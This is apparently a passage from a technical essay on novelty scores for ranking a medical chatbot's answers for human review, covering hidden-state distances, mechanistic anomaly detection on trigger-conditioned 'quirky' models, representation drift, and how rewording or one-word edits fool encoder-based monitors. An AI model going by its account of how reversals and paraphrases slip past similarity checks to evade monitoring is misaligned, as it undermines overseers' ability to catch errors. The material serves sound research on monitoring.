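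Hidden states also reflect how the policy arrived at its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, so no text encoder can separate them, but the computation behind it may differ. Similarly, the chatbot could recommend the standard dose because it considered the patient's kidney function or because it ignored the patient's kidney function.

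At the final layer, wording matters for a specific reason. The policy turns its final hidden state h into a probability for each token v in its vocabulary:

p(v) = e^(w_v · h) / (sum of e^(w_u · h) over every token u)

Each w is a learned vector for one token, so the log-odds between tokens a and b are (w_a − w_b) · h. Suppose the policy gives "renal" 99 times the probability of "kidney" in leaflet style, and the reverse in casual style. The log-odds of "renal" over "kidney" are then 4.6 in leaflet style and −4.6 in casual style. The two values of h must therefore differ along w_a − w_b, even though the claim is the same.

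The policy uses the final layer's state only to predict the next token. When it computes later tokens, it draws on the states of the layers below. Training therefore shapes the final state only through the next token, although other information from earlier layers can remain in it. Averaging the final states over an answer gives the average log-odds between every pair of tokens, so the average summarizes the vocabulary that was likely at each step. Content affects this average when it changes which word is likely, such as "half" or "full" before "dose". The policy also uses middle-layer states to compute later tokens, so those states can hold facts that matter only several sentences later.

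### The elliptical bonus

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the policy's final-layer states to choose which of its outputs to check. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Sample a large pool of responses, usually 6,400.
2. Average each response's final-layer states over its tokens, and reduce the result to 512 coordinates with a random projection.
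3. Subtract the pool's average vector from every response.
4. Choose the first response at random.
5. Choose the response with the highest elliptical bonus, update the bonus and repeat.

With m responses chosen so far, the bonus of a response with vector h is

bonus(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_m h_mᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, h₁ to h_m are the vectors already chosen, and λ is a constant that they set to 1.

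This bonus is close to the regularised Mahalanobis distance. Dividing Σ by m gives the average of the outer products plus λ/m on the diagonal, so the bonus is 1/m times a squared Mahalanobis distance with ε = λ/m. The formula measures from the origin without subtracting a mean, but step 3 makes the origin the average response to that prompt, which removes much of what the prompt contributes to every vector. A clinic with only one answer per question couldn't centre its vectors this way.

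The more useful difference for a reviewer is that the algorithm updates the elliptical bonus after each pick. If a response has a bonus of b when the algorithm chooses it, an exact copy then has a bonus of b/(1 + b). A bonus of 9 falls to 0.9 after one pick and to 0.47 after a second, while a vector at right angles to everything chosen keeps its full bonus. A fixed novelty score could fill the pharmacist's first 40 places with versions of one strange answer, whereas the elliptical bonus would lead the algorithm to choose a different answer after the first.

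But λ makes the ranking depend on the scale of the hidden states, as ε did. For a vector in a direction that no pick has covered, the bonus is its squared length divided by λ. Fewer than 512 picks can't cover every direction, so the early choices favour long vectors in directions where the states vary most.

### Does the bonus find different content?

Tuyls and colleagues counted how many responses an automatic checker had to examine before it found a correct one. They report that, for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, their selection method improved on random selection by over 50% on two sets of maths problems, a set of Python exercises, and a game of combining four numbers to make 24. The gains were larger for stronger models, and with Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct the method did no better than random selection or did worse. Averaging over tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the last token's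 state.

The largest gains came on the hardest questions. With Phi-4, the hardest number games needed about a third as many checks. Correct responses to hard questions are rare, so selecting unusual responses may find one sooner. This suggests the final-layer states reflect something about the solution as well as its wording. However, the experiment measured correctness, and nobody labelled whether the chosen responses used different methods or made different mistakes.

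Selection stopped helping when the responses were sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the less coherent responses looked novel without being correct. We would expect this if unlikely wording produces unusual final states. A pharmacist who used this score to order answers for review could see garbled ones first.

The paper also suggests using the method where checking is expensive, for example when experts must give feedback. Its preliminary experiment used proteins, whose real properties must be established in a laboratory. A generative model produced 2,048 candidate sequences at each of many lengths, and two computed scores replaced laboratory tests. Random selection needed 240.3 candidates on average to find a plausible one, while the elliptical bonus needed 6.7. However, no expert labelled anything, and the vectors came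 from a separate protein encoder instead of the generating model, so the experiment supports the selection rule more than it supports using the policy's own states.

None of the experiments compares the policy's states with a sentence encoder. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* also improved results on contest maths with novelty rewards based on text encoders, but its training set-up differs too much to tell from the figures which representation is better.

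Tuyls and colleagues also used their bonus in training, adding it to the reward for correct answers. On AIME 2024 problems, their version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did as well with 80 attempts as ordinary reinforcement learning did with 256. They gave no bonus when every response to a question was wrong, because giving one hurt performance. The pharmacist, however, wants to find the unfamiliar answer in just such a group of wrong ones.

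### Prediction error as novelty

A novelty score can also use a network's weights in place of a reference set of stored vectors. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, train a small network while the policy is generating. For each token, the network predicts the final layer's state from the first layer's state. The novelty score is the length of the error vector, the true state minus the prediction. Because the network keeps learning, its error falls on patterns the policy repeats and stays high on unfamiliar ones.

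Using prediction error instead of distance changes what counts as new. A distance compares two final states, while the prediction error depends on how a state changes between the first layer and the last. The same word can have similar first-layer states in two answers but different final states because the context differs. In principle, the prediction error should discount some variation in wording that is already visible at the first layer.

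Zeng and colleagues use the error to steer generation. They raise a token's score when the policy favours it more than the small network predicted:

new score = s + β(s − ŝ)

Here s is the policy's score for the token before conversion to a probability, ŝ is the score computed from the predicted state, and β is 0.25. In three runs with Qwen3-8B, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved in 64 attempts rose from 70% to 80%, or three more problems out of 30. On AIME 2025 the share rose from 58.9% to 67.8% with 64 attempts but fell from 51.4% to 46.2% with eight.

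When Zeng and colleagues replaced the error vector with random noise of the same length, the gain on AIME 2024 disappeared, so the vector's direction carries useful information. It's less clear that this information concerns meaning, because the steering formula passes the error through the same weights that turn states into words. A variant that learned to predict word probabilities solved only 53.3% of the problems, but they attribute this to unstable training, so the comparison doesn't separate meaning from wording. In story writing, the average cosine similarity between outputs fell only from 0.58 to 0.57, although a language-model judge ranked the stories the most diverse of those compared.

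A clinic could train such a network on the answers it has on file and average the network's error over each new answer, but the paper doesn't test that use.

### Detecting unusual computation

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies novelty scores to a model's internal activity to flag outputs that arise in an unusual way. EleutherAI, a research group, has tested it on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appears. The researchers give the detector only easy Alice examples, then test whether it can separate hard Bob examples from hard Alice examples.

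In the first version, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the detector used probes, which are small classifiers that predict the model's answer from each layer. It joined their outputs into one vector and computed the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for this experiment, but notes that a detector could be perfectly accurate just by recognizing the name.

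Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character and tested the detector on names missing from its reference set. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, detection improved on only one task and often got much worse. Some of the earlier success apparently came from a single word in the prompt.

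The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance on activations, averaged over layers. It covers five tasks on which both models had learned to switch methods:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| Population of cities | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.532 |

So the same detector, used on the same population questions, works well on one model and fails on another. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of the variation to the distance between the average Alice state and the average Bob state, relative to the total variance. This distance was smaller in Llama, even though Llama clearly behaved differently for the two characters. EleutherAI concluded that these methods could fail to reliably detect unusual behaviour that matters in practice, and gave the work lower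 priority. Results from two small models can't show whether detection gets harder as models improve.

Alice and Bob sometimes give the same answer, in which case Bob's answer is correct too. On Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.828 for these questions and 0.790 for questions on which the two disagree, so detection didn't depend on Bob's answer being wrong, or even different from Alice's. This is an advantage for finding unusual computation, but the pharmacist would spend time reading correct answers.

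For the population questions, activations at Mistral's layer 1 formed clusters that matched none of the researchers' labels. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variance separated Alice from Bob, and the next separated easy questions from hard ones, a split that may reflect city size. A novelty score based on distance at layer 16 would therefore mark harder questions as new, as well as new methods.

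Johnston and colleagues found little difference between Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which scores how sparse the reference set is around a vector compared with the areas around its neighbours. Across tasks and layers, the two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97. A preliminary test of a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance gave poor results.

Changing the representation mattered more. Attribution vectors record roughly how much altering each part of the network would change the answer, so they measure the activations' effect instead of their contents. On Mistral, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution vectors and 0.513 with activations. But attribution did worse on Llama overall, and neither representation was best in every case.

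Access to unlabelled new outputs also helped. One score, which gives extra weight to directions in which the new batch varies more than the reference set, reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A clinic has such a batch, but rare errors would barely change its variance. If half the new answers shared the shift of 3 standard deviations seen in answer C (new error, leaflet wording), the variance in that direction would rise from 1 to 3.25. If only five in 10,000 shared it, the variance would rise to about 1.0045.

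### Training moves the space

Further training changes a policy's hidden states, even for the same text. Suppose an update shifts every vector by half a standard deviation along each of 512 directions. Measured against the old mean and covariance, a familiar answer's squared distance rises by 512 × 0.25 = 128 on average. That is four times its normal standard deviation of 32 under the Gaussian model, so nearly every answer now looks new, including exact copies of answers on file. The ranking also changes, because answers that already lay in the direction of the shift move farther from the old mean than others do.

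The clinic can avoid this by running the reference answers through the updated model and refitting the mean and covariance. The shift then cancels, as does any other invertible linear change. If the clinic updated only the new answers' vectors, it would be comparing vectors from two different spaces.

An EleutherAI experiment gives some evidence from real training. The researchers fitted a normalising flow, a type of density model, to activations of the original Llama 3.1. On the fine-tuned models, its density score had an average AUROC of only 0.581. When they kept the flow's transformation but fitted a new mean and covariance to trusted examples from the fine-tuned models, the AUROC rose to 0.737, about the same as for untransformed activations. EleutherAI could not tell whether fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the distribution, but refitting the mean and covariance helped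 whatever the cause.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much drift a detector can tolerate. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's hidden states, then disturbed the states without changing the classifier. Its AUROC started between 0.85 and 0.90. Disturbances below σ = 0.01 did little harm, but at σ = 0.028 the AUROC was 0.4975, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team monitoring confidence could miss the failure.

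These figures warrant caution. The paper equates σ = 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree, but its formula for random drift adds noise with standard deviation σ to each of 896 coordinates of a vector of length 1. The noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns the vector by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports a collapse when the same small vector is added to every state. This result is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should change a linear classifier's score by almost the same amount for every comment and leave the AUROC nearly intact. The main limitation is that the drift is simulated, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of drift in real model updates as unknown. A clinic could measure its own drift by encoding the same answers before and after an update.

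Using a frozen copy of the policy keeps the reference vectors valid. Tuyls and colleagues did this during reinforcement learning, computing the bonus from the original model's states while the policy changed. The extra pass through the original model made each training step take about 1.37 times as long. The frozen copy processes the same prompt and answer, but its states no longer reflect the computation that produced the answer. If an update changes how the chatbot handles kidney function without changing what it writes, the frozen copy's states will stay the same.

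## When does a familiar error look new because it is worded differently?

When the answers on file are all worded alike, a novelty score can rank answer B (old error, casual wording) above answer C (new error, leaflet wording), even if the encoder gives content its full weight. Under Mahalanobis distance, a small difference in wording then adds a lot to the score, because the answers on file barely vary in that direction.

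### How uniform wording inflates the score

Suppose one chatbot wrote every answer on file in the same leaflet tone. Wording then has a standard deviation of only 0.25, while content has a standard deviation of 1. Take a milder version of B, whose wording lies 2 units from the mean instead of 4, and leave C at 3 units of content. Their squared distances are

B: (2 / 0.25)² = 64

C: (3 / 1)² = 9

B gets seven times C's score, although C lies further from the mean in ordinary distance.

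Relative Mahalanobis distance doesn't help. Against the same background of general health writing as before, B scores 63.75 and C still scores 0.

Nearest-neighbour distance can fail here too, by scoring B as more novel than C. Of the 300 answers on file, one or two probably lie more than 2.5 units out on C's side of the content axis, so C has a neighbour about half a unit away. B's nearest neighbour is more than a unit away because no answer on file is worded much like it.

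In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) measured how much low-variance directions contribute to the score. They used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and sorted the 512 directions of its vectors by variance. Classification accuracy was 94.1% with the nine highest-variance directions and 20.5% with the other 503. Yet those 503 directions detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, the same as all 512. The detector could therefore rely almost entirely on features that carry little information about an image's class. Janiak and colleagues found that other image models behave differently, so a team can't assume that its own encoder follows this pattern.

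### Adding paraphrases to the reference set

The clinic can use a language model to rewrite the old answers in other tones. After someone checks that each rewrite still contains the original error, the clinic adds the rewrites to its file and refits the mean and covariance. Once the standard deviation for wording is 2, B scores (2/2)² = 1 and C still scores 9.

C can move ahead with far fewer paraphrases than that. If a share f of the file consists of answers reworded by 2 units in B's direction, the mean moves towards B and the variance grows, so B scores

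4(1 − f)² / (0.0625 + 4f(1 − f))

With 2% paraphrases B's score falls from 64 to 27, and with 10% it falls to 7.7, just below C's.

A similar remedy worked in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on detecting misaligned behaviour that a monitor's developers did not foresee. On harmless Swahili text, Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms 98.4% of the time. Adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the reference set cut this to 7.6%, and the monitor's overall recall of misaligned outputs stayed about as high. But widening the set also lowers the scores of misaligned outputs written in Swahili, and overall recall doesn't show how many of those the monitor would still catch.

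When the clinic adds paraphrases, B's score falls but C's does not rise. If the vectors have 512 coordinates, C's extra 9 points are still small compared with the ordinary variation in familiar answers' scores. B outranks C about 87% of the time before the change, and C outranks B only about 57% of the time after it. The pharmacist reads fewer reworded errors, but she finds the kidney error only slightly sooner than she would by reading at random.

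Widening the file can also hide errors that show partly in the wording. If C sounded a little more confident than the answers on file, by 1 unit on the wording axis, that would add 16 to its score with the original file but only 0.25 with the widened one. The colleague who audits changes in tone would miss B altogether. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how a model's hidden states change between layers and reports that the most informative anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions. Some directions in which rewording inflates the score may therefore also carry signals a reviewer needs.

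Paraphrases cover only the kinds of variation that someone thought to include. A file expanded with casual rewrites may still have almost no spread in the directions that represent bulleted lists, Polish text or the style of a replacement chatbot. The rewriting model also has its own style, and it may correct a dosing error when it was only meant to change the tone, so someone has to check the rewrites.

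The clinic would need more rewrites with nearest-neighbour distance, because having a casual milligram error on file doesn't make a casual spelling error look familiar. Covering 20 kinds of error in five tones would take 100 entries. Mahalanobis distance needs examples of each tone but not of every combination, as long as a tone moves the vector in roughly the same direction whatever the error.

### How much style do the vectors record?

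No published experiment appears to have tested how a novelty score ranks reworded versions of known errors. The available evidence comes from tests that vary style, language or source and measure how the vectors change.

*Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) uses two related tests. The first gives a model two sentences that paraphrase each other in different styles, such as one formal and one informal. The model has to match them by style to another such pair on an unrelated subject, so content can't help. Matching with vectors from plain RoBERTa, the pretrained language model, was correct 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and was correct every time when the styles differed in the use of contractions.

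The second test compares a sentence with two others, one in the same style with different content and one with the same content in a different style. Plain RoBERTa rated the same-style sentence closer only 5% of the time, and never when the styles differed in their use of contractions. So although its vectors reliably record contractions, a change of subject outweighs them. This result gives the clinic little reassurance, because the answers in its queue are about related subjects.

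The team then trained RoBERTa to recognise authors on Reddit. To stop it from relying on topic, they contrasted each author's post with another person's post from the same conversation. The best version chose style over content 42% of the time. Versions trained with randomly chosen contrasting posts recognised authors with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 on random posts, but only 0.58 on posts from the same conversation. Much of their apparent sensitivity to style was sensitivity to topic, so the single wording axis in the clinic example is a simplification.

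Plain RoBERTa's vectors also grouped posts by surface features. One cluster held 86.7% of the posts. Three smaller ones differed mostly in length, with averages from 15 to 1,278 characters, and in whether the post contained a web link. If a chatbot began adding a link to its dosing answers, those answers might therefore look new even if its mistakes stayed the same.

Sentence encoders also keep some of this information, but less of it. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict linguistic features from the vectors of 40 models. They left out features likely to depend on meaning, such as the number of named entities, and divided the values of each remaining feature into five equal groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

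| Model | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Pretrained, no encoder training | 57.9% |
| E5-large-v2 | Sentence encoder | 49.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Sentence encoder | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Text-generating model | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Sentence encoder | 43.0% |

These accuracies show that the information is present, but not how much it contributes to a distance. On most of the benchmark's other tasks, such as grouping texts by author or register, the sentence encoders did worse than most of the encoders built for style.

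Further training can also change a chatbot's style enough to affect its novelty scores. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared three ways of training a model to give less predictable responses, and measured length, formatting and function words (words like "the" and "you") instead of relying only on an embedding model. One method, DARLING, raised the average response from 261 to 410 tokens, doubled the use of lists and changed the function words most. The paper concludes that much of this model's deviation was in style, not content. Another method, DGRPO, cut the average response to 23 tokens. If the clinic's chatbot were trained in either way, nearly all its answers could look new at once, including those with familiar errors.

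### Why encoders trained on paraphrases still react to wording

Developers train sentence encoders to place paraphrases close together, and the encoders do place paraphrases closer together than unrelated texts. But the answers in a review queue all concern the same task, so the useful test is whether an encoder places an old answer closer to its paraphrase than to a similar answer with a different error.

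Adeola tested one small encoder, F2LLM-v2-80M, on both comparisons. In the first, the encoder received a text, a restyled version of it and a restyled text with different content. It placed the two versions of the same text closer together 99.87% of the time. The second used 8,327 passages from sources such as Wikipedia and medical abstracts. For each passage, a language model wrote a longer rewrite with the same facts and a near-copy with one fact changed. The encoder placed the longer rewrite closer to the original than the near-copy was only 0.42% of the time.

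The average cosine distances from this encoder show the difference in scale:

| Texts compared | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|
| A passage and a near-copy with one fact changed | 0.008 |
| A passage and a longer rewrite with the same facts | 0.173 |
| The same content in different styles | 0.210 |
| A short sentence and one that follows from it | 0.477 |
| A short sentence and one that contradicts it | 0.701 |

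The rewrite moved the vector about 21 times as far as the factual change did. If answer C were a leaflet answer with only the recommended dose changed, this encoder would probably rank B well above C for novelty.

The test is close to an extreme case because the factual change is often a single word in a passage of about 116 words, while the rewrites average 574 words. The encoder also cuts off the endings of the 16.8% of rewrites that exceed its length limit. Length doesn't fully explain the result, because even among the quarter of rewrites that expanded the passage least, the altered copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was, by 0.119 on average. The last two rows of the table show that the encoder responds to contradiction when people write the second sentence afresh, so a kidney error that changed the whole recommendation might stand out more than a single altered number.

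Topics vary little in a queue of dosing answers. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) cites earlier work on identifying authors, which suggests that features based on style help most in such collections, while features based on content may suit collections with more varied topics.

Mahalanobis distance cancels any rescaling of an axis, so even an encoder that had learned to suppress wording could lose that advantage. If training shrank the wording axis to a tenth of its original scale, B would still score 64. Adding a constant of ε = 0.01 to the variances would preserve most of the advantage, with B scoring 3.8 and C scoring 8.9.

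### The same error in another language

Translating an answer changes almost every word but keeps the claim. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent translations of the same sentence in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They used information imbalance, which measures whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in one language are also near it in the other, on a scale from 0 (the neighbourhoods match perfectly) to 1 (they are unrelated). Translations are most alike in the middle layers, after the model has processed the content and before it starts selecting words.

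Even there, the hidden states of a sentence and its translation match imperfectly. The paper's explanation is that a model can't discard the details of a language while it still needs them to predict the next word, so each layer carries them forward. To test this, the paper subtracts from each layer's hidden states whatever a linear formula can predict from the layer before. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences from the European Parliament paired with Romanian and Polish translations, the remainder was more alike across languages than the raw states at most layers. This supports the view that raw hidden states contain language-specific information that partly obscures the shared content. The paper calls the remainder "layerwise novelty", but the remainder doesn't measure distance from a reference set.

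The paper also distinguishes matching neighbourhoods from matching positions. Polish milligram errors could cluster together just as the English ones do, while the whole Polish collection lies far from the English one. A novelty score that compares a Polish answer with an English file works only if the positions match.

In small models that the team trained on artificial languages, neighbourhoods matched across languages even without mixed-language text, but positions matched only when some training sentences mixed the two languages. Halving the share of mixed text roughly doubled the training data needed for positions to match. Real training data contain some mixed text, so the clinic can't infer from this experiment how its own chatbot behaves. The clinic could test this by encoding a few dozen old answers and their translations, then measuring the distance between each answer and its translation.

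### Reworded ideas in machine-written research

The closest real case of familiar content passing as new comes from research proposals. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 research documents written by language models. In 12 documents (24%), the experts found that the method matched earlier work point by point or borrowed a significant part of it, and the earlier work's authors confirmed this. Including cases where those authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%).

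One proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what a published paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and every step of its method had a counterpart in that paper. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the proposal for novelty without noticing the overlap. The experts who were told to presume copying may have been biased toward finding it. In four cases, the original authors lowered the experts' similarity score by two or more points on the five-point scale, and the confirmed figures account for these changes.

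To test automated checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. They ran 36 of these through OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker.

| Check | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the original paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the original paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o with a literature search | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a literature search | 51.3% |
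| OpenScholar | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% |

Both language models usually recognised a reworded idea when they had the original beside it, but finding the original was harder. OpenScholar searches 237 million passage vectors for near neighbours, so its failure is consistent with the idea that rewording can move a text away from its source. Because it also uses keywords, the result doesn't isolate the effect of vector distance. Newer models may do better. Every item in the test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often each check would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied.

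The clinic's search is easier because it covers a few hundred answers on file instead of millions of passages. The clinic could show the pharmacist the closest old answers beside each new one, and ask her which error on file the new answer repeats, if any, before asking whether its error is new.

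## When does a new error look familiar?

A new error can get a low novelty score when it uses almost the same words as an answer on file. Suppose the clinic's file contains the correct answer "Halve the dose if the patient's kidneys are failing." After an update, the chatbot writes "Do not halve the dose if the patient's kidneys are failing." Other dangerous edits are just as small. An answer may say 50 mg instead of 5 mg, or that drug A weakens drug B when the reverse is true. A line of dosing software may test whether kidney function is above 30 instead of below it.

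Distance to the nearest answer on file is a poor way to find a new error that closely resembles one of those answers. The score can't exceed the distance to the similar answer, and adding more answers to the file can't raise it. Whether the pharmacist reads the new answer in time depends on how this small distance compares with those of harmless answers in the queue.

### How far a small edit moves the vector

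A high similarity between a sentence and its negation doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, because harmless rewordings might be even more similar. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a sentence about research grants differed in two words, but both stated that funding may be available. Their vectors from the sentence encoder SONAR had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Inserting "not" gave a similarity of 0.98, so the contradiction looked more familiar than the harmless rewording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders failed a similar one-sentence test.

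In a larger comparison, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check in a working AI-agent system that should raise an alarm when a rewrite changes the meaning of an instruction. The check raises the alarm when cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised none for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" left the similarity at 0.9608.

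The similarities ran from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the altered instructions and from 0.869 to 0.993 for 15 faithful rewrites, so moving the threshold would not have helped much. The table gives AUROCs for each kind of edit, with altered instructions as the new items and faithful rewrites as the familiar ones:

| Edit | First set | Second set, written separately |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
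| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

All eight are below 0.5, so the score more often ranks the altered instruction as the familiar one. The score did far worse on changed quantities, the pharmacist's main concern, than on negations. The exact figures are uncertain because the first set has only five faithful rewrites and the second only ten.

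In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in more encoders. They tested 13 widely used models on synthetic financial text, where 2% growth and 20% growth mean very different things, and the models generally struggled to capture numerical details. This fits Opitz and Michail's results on written measurements.

### Comparing edits with equal word overlap

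People can usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but a full restatement replaces most of its words. Frias measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" in the instruction above leaves 10 of 12 distinct words shared, a similarity of 0.83. In the main test set, typical reversals had a similarity of about 0.72 to the original, and full restatements about 0.06.

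Frias compared these reversals and restatements using nine encoder set-ups and 20 original texts. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the vector farther, between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far as the reversal did. The encoders may barely record the reversal, or they may just respond more strongly to the change of wording.

To separate these explanations, Frias used variants of each text that kept or reversed its meaning and shared either many or few words with it. When word overlap was equal, the reversal moved the vector farther than the paraphrase in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest encoders distinguished reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 when both shared about 72% of their words with the original. The encoder used in the audited system was near chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

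The same reversed instruction can rank high or low depending on the rest of the queue. If the chatbot fills in a fixed template, harmless answers also share most of their words with the file, and a strong encoder would tend to rank the reversal above them. If it phrases its advice freely instead, even the strongest of these encoders would probably rank the reversal near the bottom.

Correcting the score for word overlap did not solve the problem reliably. Frias fitted a classifier to cosine and Jaccard similarity together. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on altered and faithful rewrites, was 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. In the first set, faithful rewrites mostly shared fewer words with the original than altered ones, while in the second their overlap varied widely. These test sets are small, and a language model wrote the matched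 pairs, so the pattern needs checking on real answers.

### Swapped roles, opposites and broader terms

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) automated such edits in *Sentence Smith*. A parser turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, a rule changes one part of the graph, and a generator turns the result into text. "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". A paraphrase such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" shares fewer words with the original than the edited sentence does, so an encoder that relies on wording will rate the wrong sentence as closer to the original. Two annotators each checked 200 of the edited sentences and judged that at least 98% had changed in meaning.

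*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to more than 275 languages. The test compares an English sentence and an edited version of it with a translation of the original. The encoder passes if it places the translation closer to the original than to the edited version. The translation usually shares few words with either English sentence, so word overlap gives the edited version little advantage.

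None of the encoders passed every case. Negation was the easiest edit on all three collections of texts. Swapped roles, opposites and broader terms (such as "bird" for "penguin") were harder, in no consistent order. Accuracy was also lower on longer texts, even though each edit changed only one sentence. Like Frias's results, these results suggest that a clinic shouldn't test an encoder on negation alone, because the encoder may do worse on other changes of meaning.

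Passing this test doesn't guarantee a useful novelty score. An encoder passes if the edit lowers the similarity by even 0.001, but a shift that small would still leave the edited answer at the bottom of the queue. The generator may also change more than the intended wording, which could make the test easier than a true one-word change would. None of these studies tested program code, where a single character can reverse a comparison.

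### Mathematical answers that share the same symbols

Two answers can also look alike when neither is an edited copy of the other. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Even different results are mostly written with the same ten digits and a few symbols. They counted 107 distinct tokens in a 5,234-token sample of algebra answers, compared with 1,832 in 5,000 tokens of translations.

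Wang and colleagues plotted sentence-encoder vectors for answers from four branches of mathematics and found that the branches overlapped heavily, while translations from four subject areas formed clearer groups. They call the crowding of mathematical answers "pattern collapse". The legal sentences in the earlier translation experiments may have looked familiar for a similar reason.

Including the worked solution did not make the branches reliably separable. The team treated one branch as familiar and another as new, and applied Mahalanobis distance to vectors from SimCSE, a sentence encoder. AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.924 across pairs of branches.

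### The trajectory score

Wang and colleagues' alternative is to measure how an output's distance from familiar outputs changes between the layers of the generating model:

1. At each layer l, average the hidden states over the output's tokens to get a vector y_l.
2. Compute f(y_l), its squared Mahalanobis distance from familiar outputs at the same layer.
3. Average the absolute changes from layer to layer.

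For a model with L layers after the initial token vectors, the score is

TV = (|f(y₁) − f(y₀)| + |f(y₂) − f(y₁)| + … + |f(y_L) − f(y_{L−1})|) / L

Suppose one answer's distances are 10, 12, 11 and 12, and another's are 10, 30, 8 and 12. Both end at 12, so the final layer alone can't separate them, but their trajectory scores are 1.3 and 15.3. If the distance only rises, however, the intermediate values cancel and the score is the last distance minus the first, divided by L.

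The team trained Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL on MultiArith, a set of 600 primary-school arithmetic problems, of which they kept 240 for testing. Ten other sets served as new data. Five covered harder mathematics, such as geometry and number theory, and five contained other word problems. These AUROCs are averages over each group of five:

| Score | Llama2, harder mathematics | Llama2, other word problems | GPT2-XL, harder mathematics | GPT2-XL, other word problems |
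|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis, question, first layer | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis, answer, final layer | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Trajectory score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
| Trajectory score, smoothed | 0.933 | 0.570 | 0.965 | 0.942 |

The smoothed version takes differences over several layers to reduce the effect of outliers. It helped GPT2-XL on harder mathematics but did badly on other word problems with Llama2. The paper reports the best of five smoothing settings, so a team without novel examples to help it choose a setting could do worse.

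In Llama2, the states of familiar and new problems changed by similar amounts up to about layer 20. After that, the changes became small again for familiar problems but stayed larger for new ones. Wang and colleagues call this "early stabilization" and suggest that the model has largely finished solving familiar problems by then.

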